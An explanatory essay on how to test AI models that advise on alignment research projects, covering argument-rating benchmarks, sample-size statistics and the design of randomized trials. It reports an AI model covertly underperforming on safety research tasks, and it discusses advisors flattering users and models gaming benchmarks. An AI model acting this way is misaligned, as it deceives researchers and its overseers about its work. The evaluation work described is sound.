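The better the advice, the more of the choice a team can safely hand over, but accuracy is only one part of the advice's quality. A model can judge a project correctly and still change its verdict when the asker sounds hopeful, which the three-framing test would reveal. It can also give every team the same correct answer and lead too many of them to the same work, which only a measure of diversity across many users would show. Finally, it can give good advice without improving people's decisions.

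An advisor that is right 70% of the time can improve a team's choices or make them worse, depending on when the team follows its advice. Suppose a team faces 100 choices between two projects. Alone, it would pick the better project 65 times, and its advisor would pick it 70 times. They agree on 85 choices and are right on 60 of them. On the other 15, the advisor is right ten times and the team five times. The team would make 75 good choices if it followed the advisor only on those ten, but if it followed the advisor only on the other five, it would make 60, fewer than it would have made alone.

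### Rating arguments instead of projects

People may find it easier to agree on whether an objection is sound than on which project is best. For example, philosophers still dispute whether utilitarianism is correct, but its supporters and opponents often agree that a particular objection to it is serious. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) based a test called LMCA on this idea in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*.

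The LMCA test has 560 texts that each defend a position, on topics such as AI safety, ethics and decision theory, and 1,461 arguments against them. Experts score each argument from 0 to 1 on seven criteria, including whether it attacks something central to the position, whether the attack succeeds and how good the argument is overall. A model then rates the same arguments. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the model's LMCA score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100.

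One text contains an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection fails because that premise only reports a belief. Three experts rated the objection 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. A better critique, which all three experts rated 0.95 or higher, is that the second premise contains the moral claim.

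The experts' ratings were closer to each other than the models' ratings were to theirs. In a 2025 version of the dataset, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 on average, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The ratings from GPT-5, then the best model, differed from Cooper's by 0.208 on the same arguments. Researchers who rated safety proposals for TASTE while working alone agreed barely more often than expected by chance, so arguments seem easier to judge than projects. But Cooper and Oesterheld work together and share a detailed rubric, which would also raise their agreement.

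Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, so a high score mostly measures agreement with one person. Cooper and colleagues also warn that a model could score well by recognizing writing styles, because model-written critiques in the dataset tend to be weak and the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong.

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, developed at Redwood Research with Anthropic. Two other tests supply 20% each:

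- ACCoRD checks whether a model's answers are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't give "A and B" a higher probability than another copy of it gives to A alone. The index uses 567 such checks that people have approved.
- DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which somebody predicts the model's behavior or the model deals with copies of itself.

A score of 0 on the index corresponds to guessing. Cooper and colleagues estimate that noise in LMCA's human ratings limits the best achievable score to about 91. As of August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and DTBench had little room left to show further improvement, since Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of its questions correctly.

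The index is a better guide to how well a model argues than to how well it chooses projects. A model can be perfectly consistent while all its estimates are too optimistic, and solving puzzles about copies has little to do with deciding whether to build a detector. Opus 5 leads the index but scored 51% on TASTE, while Fable 5 scored lower on the index and did best on TASTE. TASTE is too noisy for results from two models to prove that the skills are unrelated, but a high index score can't replace a test on actual projects.

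LMCA may be more useful for testing critics. Cooper and colleagues can have one model write a new argument against a text and a second model rate it after reading the rubric and several arguments that experts have scored. They find these ratings fairly accurate. The same method could test criticism of research plans if experts first rated enough objections to real plans.

### Guessing a paper's missing experiments

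A LessWrong project from 2026 tested whether models can "autocomplete" safety research. Models received only the main finding from each of four recent papers and proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments per paper. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether any proposal matched an experiment the original researchers had run. A matching proposal had to vary the same thing in the same way, but it didn't have to predict the right result.

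| Subject of the paper | Removed experiments | Found by GPT-5.5 | Found by Claude Fable 5 | Found by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching a model its intended values before its final training | 8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 8 |
| Whether models notice text that others insert into their answers | 12 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 10 |
| Alignment during a model's earliest training | 9 | 5.0 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Misbehavior that only certain cues trigger | 7 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2 |

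The figures for single models are averages over four runs. Results varied more between papers than between models. In the hardest paper, five of the seven missing experiments concerned inoculation prompting, a method that prompts a model to behave badly during training so that it won't do so when not prompted to. No model proposed this method, and even when given one of the five results, the models never proposed the two experiments that required the most insight.

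They did propose other sensible experiments, such as giving the altered model to testers who don't know the trigger to see whether they can find it. Such proposals earn no credit, because only one paper's approach counts as correct in the scoring.

The scoring is also generous in one way, because it doesn't penalize useless proposals, which a team would have to sort through to find the good ones. GPT-5.5 found 6.0 of the eight experiments in the easiest paper when it could make 64 proposals, but only 2.2 when it could make four.

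The project's check for leaked answers was unreliable. It excluded two models from the last column for the paper on early training because they seemed to have memorized that paper. A reader pointed out that one of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, came out two months before the paper. The project's creator agreed that the check was poor, and both the creator and the reader thought it unlikely that any model had memorized the papers.

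AISafetyResearchBench would cover a wider range of work, but it is only a proposal, which frmsaul published on November 22, 2026, and it has no tasks, reference answers or scores yet. frmsaul's examples are problems where progress can be measured with a number, such as finding what researchers have hidden in a model or making a model harder to jailbreak. A benchmark like this could show which tasks to give to which model. It could also catch a model that deliberately does badly at safety research, which frmsaul considers a current concern because OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on such tasks. As frmsaul acknowledges, people would still have to decide which numbers are worth improving, so even a perfect score would be little evidence that a model gives good advice on what to study.

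### What should count as the right answer?

Every test of an advisor needs a reference answer to compare its advice with. The four main options fail in different ways.

| Reference answer | What it catches | What it misses | Time to an answer | How easy it is to game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert agreement | Advice that informed people find weak | Mistakes the experts share, and good ideas they don't yet appreciate | Hours to weeks | Easy, with persuasive writing and familiar topics |
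| Later results | Projects that sound good and then fail | Projects nobody tried, and whether a successful result mattered | Months | Hard, although an advisor can favor projects that are sure to work |
| Later citations or publications | Work that other researchers didn't find useful | Unpopular, unpublished or very slow work | One to several years | Fairly easy, by recommending popular topics |
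| Planted faults | Critics that overlook a known flaw or condemn a sound plan | Flaws nobody thought to plant, and which project is best | Minutes | Easy if the faults are known, harder if they are new |

Expert ratings are not very stable over time. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025) reports a study in which 63 researchers at Duke University rated seven ideas in each of two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Without their knowledge, one idea appeared in both rounds. The reliability of their overall ratings for it was 0.59, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their first score. A single researcher's score would have to change by more than 4.4 points out of 10 to show with confidence that their opinion had really changed.

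Zhang and colleagues tuned a model to the first round of ratings and used it to select the AI ideas for the second. The new ideas seemed better, but the improvement disappeared after they corrected for the change in scores for the one idea rated in both rounds. That correction is uncertain, because the change averaged only 0.44 points and could easily be chance. Any team that compares two versions of an advisor several months apart needs a firmer baseline, which it could get with little extra work by repeating a few ideas in each round.

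Grant success can also be a misleading measure of an advisor's quality. Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding—But at What Cost?* (2026) reports that scientists who use AI to draft grant proposals win more money, but their ideas may be less likely to advance their fields. The study covered proposals that two large universities sent to the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation. Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026) reports that proposals with more AI involvement were more similar to recently funded work. AI use was not randomly assigned, so the scientists who used it may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, judging an advisor by the grants its users win could reward it for making proposals more conventional.

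Later results are the best of the four for judging a choice that has already led to an experiment. But they exist only for projects that somebody carried out, which are usually those that looked best beforehand. Occasionally trying a randomly chosen low-ranked project would provide some evidence about what the ranking misses.

### How many comparisons a test needs

Suppose a team would accept an advisor that picks the better of two projects 60% of the time, and wants to know whether a new one reaches 70%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a 5% significance test, the standard calculation, which NIST's *Sample sizes required* derives in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, gives

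((1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.1)² ≈ 181 pairs

With the 92 pairs in TASTE, the test would miss the difference about half the time. The number also depends on what the team compares.

| Comparison | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| A 70% advisor against a fixed standard of 60% | 181 |
| A 65% advisor against a fixed standard of 60% | about 740 |
| A 70% and a 60% advisor on the same pairs, with unrelated errors | about 360 |
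| The same two advisors, if only one of them is right on 20% of pairs | about 155 |

Comparing two advisors usually takes more pairs than checking one against a fixed standard, because chance affects both scores. If the advisors mostly make the same mistakes, fewer pairs are needed, because the difference between their scores comes only from pairs that one gets right and the other gets wrong. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for planning such comparisons on shared questions.

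These figures assume that each pair provides independent evidence. Three proposals for one question make three pairs, but a single error in interpreting the question could make a model get all three wrong. If results for pairs from the same question have a correlation of 0.3, a test with three pairs per question needs 1 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.6 times as many pairs, or about 290 instead of 181. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, accounts for this correlation by resampling whole groups of related items instead of individual items.

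Collecting good labels takes more work than getting the statistics right. TASTE began with 45 questions and ended with 18 usable pairs of proposals, each pair answering the same question. At that rate, 181 pairs would take about 450 questions. Four researchers spent about half an hour each on every question, so labeling would take roughly 900 hours. Planted faults take much less time to label, since whoever plants them already knows the answer.

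### Testing whether advice improves choices

Testing whether advice helps researchers choose better projects requires assigning the advice at random. Several recent experiments do part of this.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) showed that large trials are practical. In 2024, the team chose about half of 31,020 preprints at random and emailed AI feedback to their authors. Over the next month, these preprints had 12.55% more revisions than the rest, or one extra revision per 200 papers. The other authors received no email, so some of the effect may have come from reminding authors about their preprints. The experiment also didn't measure whether the feedback led anyone to a better research question.

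*Can large language models help young researchers develop new clinical research ideas?*, a 2026 comment in *The Lancet Digital Health*, describes a study in which fifteen eye specialists rated research ideas without knowing where they came from. Researchers who improved their own ideas with a model scored higher than those who worked alone, but only three people worked alone, and nobody carried out the ideas. The model brought no significant benefit when researchers developed ideas in a group discussion. If that held in a larger study, it would suggest that talking to colleagues provides much of the same benefit as the model.

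Other trials study something closer to advice on ranking. Innovation Growth Lab describes a trial in which about 400 people screen early-stage innovations with no AI help, basic help or advanced help. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), based on a field experiment in screening, concludes that AI can make decisions on objective criteria more uniform but should only complement human judgment on subjective ones. *Chatbots as Idea Evaluation Sparring Partners*, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, is designed to compare supportive, critical and balanced chatbots. Another trial in the registry (AEA RCT Registry, 2026) will follow researchers with and without AI access for about two years, long enough for some projects to finish.

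A trial for alignment research could combine these features:

1. Researchers who are about to choose a project write down several candidates and mark their favorite.
2. A random draw gives half of them two hours with the advisor. The others get two hours to think again, with papers and colleagues but no AI. In the advised group, a second draw decides whether the advisor learns which project is the favorite.
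3. Everyone submits a final choice in a standard format. Specialists rate the old favorites and final choices without knowing which are which or who had advice. Every batch includes a few repeated plans.
4. The organizers count how often two people in the same group chose the same project, and compare the groups.
5. When someone has switched projects, other teams carry out both the old favorite and the new choice. Reviewers then score the results blind.

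The unadvised group needs the extra two hours because some people will change their minds after thinking longer, with or without a model. The second draw shows whether the advisor is flattering researchers by ranking their favorites higher only when it is told which they are. Each group yields only one figure for diversity, but the organizers can estimate how large a gap chance would produce by reshuffling people between the groups thousands of times on a computer.

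Carrying out both the old and the new project is expensive, but the trial then needs far fewer researchers. Suppose a third of the advised researchers switch because of the advice, and their new projects are half a standard deviation better on average. Averaged over all advised researchers, the gain is only 0.17 standard deviations, and detecting it by comparing the two groups' final projects would take about 565 researchers in each group. Comparing the old and new projects of those who switched would take about 63 switchers, or 190 advised researchers, if the quality of the two projects is unrelated.

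Those 63 people would supply 126 projects. Carrying them out would take about 13,000 hours, at the average of 103 hours per project in the execution study by Si and colleagues. The trial would take further hours for the projects of people who switched without advice, which are needed to show how much improvement comes from reconsidering. AI agents could do part of the work, but an agent that tries harder at projects it favors would distort the comparison, so the organizers would have to give each person's two projects the same number of attempts.

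Even this trial couldn't show whether a detector that works today would matter for future models. Reviewers would still have to judge that, without being told whose advice it was.

### If developers train on the test

Once a measure is public, developers can train models to do well on it, and the score may rise without the advice getting better. Some people who build these tests want developers to compete on them. Cooper and colleagues created their dataset to help make models better at conceptual reasoning, and frmsaul hopes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind will race to build the best safety research assistant.

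Whether such a race would help depends on what the models learn. A model trained on LMCA might learn to recognize bad arguments, or it might learn that long critiques in a certain style get high marks. Since either would raise its score, testing the model on arguments from other writers, rated by other experts, would help show which it learned. If training raises the score by ten points on the original set but by only one on the new set, the model has mostly learned patterns specific to the original set.

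Keeping a test private gives some protection. Redwood Research, for example, shares LMCA only on request. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find wrong labels, as readers did with the autocomplete project's faulty memory check. Developers that commission tests privately can still train on similar tasks, and frmsaul names two small companies that already specialize in AI safety research tasks.

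Measures also differ in how well they work after they are published. Evaluators can plant new faults in new plans every month, so the method still works if one set leaks. When experts rate the advice, a model can learn their preferences from their papers and forum posts, even if it never sees the test.

Leaked answers are least likely to affect predictions about experiments that nobody has run, because the results don't exist yet. The hypothetical team could write down which of two small trials its advisor predicts will work better, run both, and record whether the prediction was right. At two comparisons a month, collecting 181 would take about seven and a half years. Thirty teams using the same version of the model could pool their records and reach that number in about three months, before a new version replaced the one they were testing.
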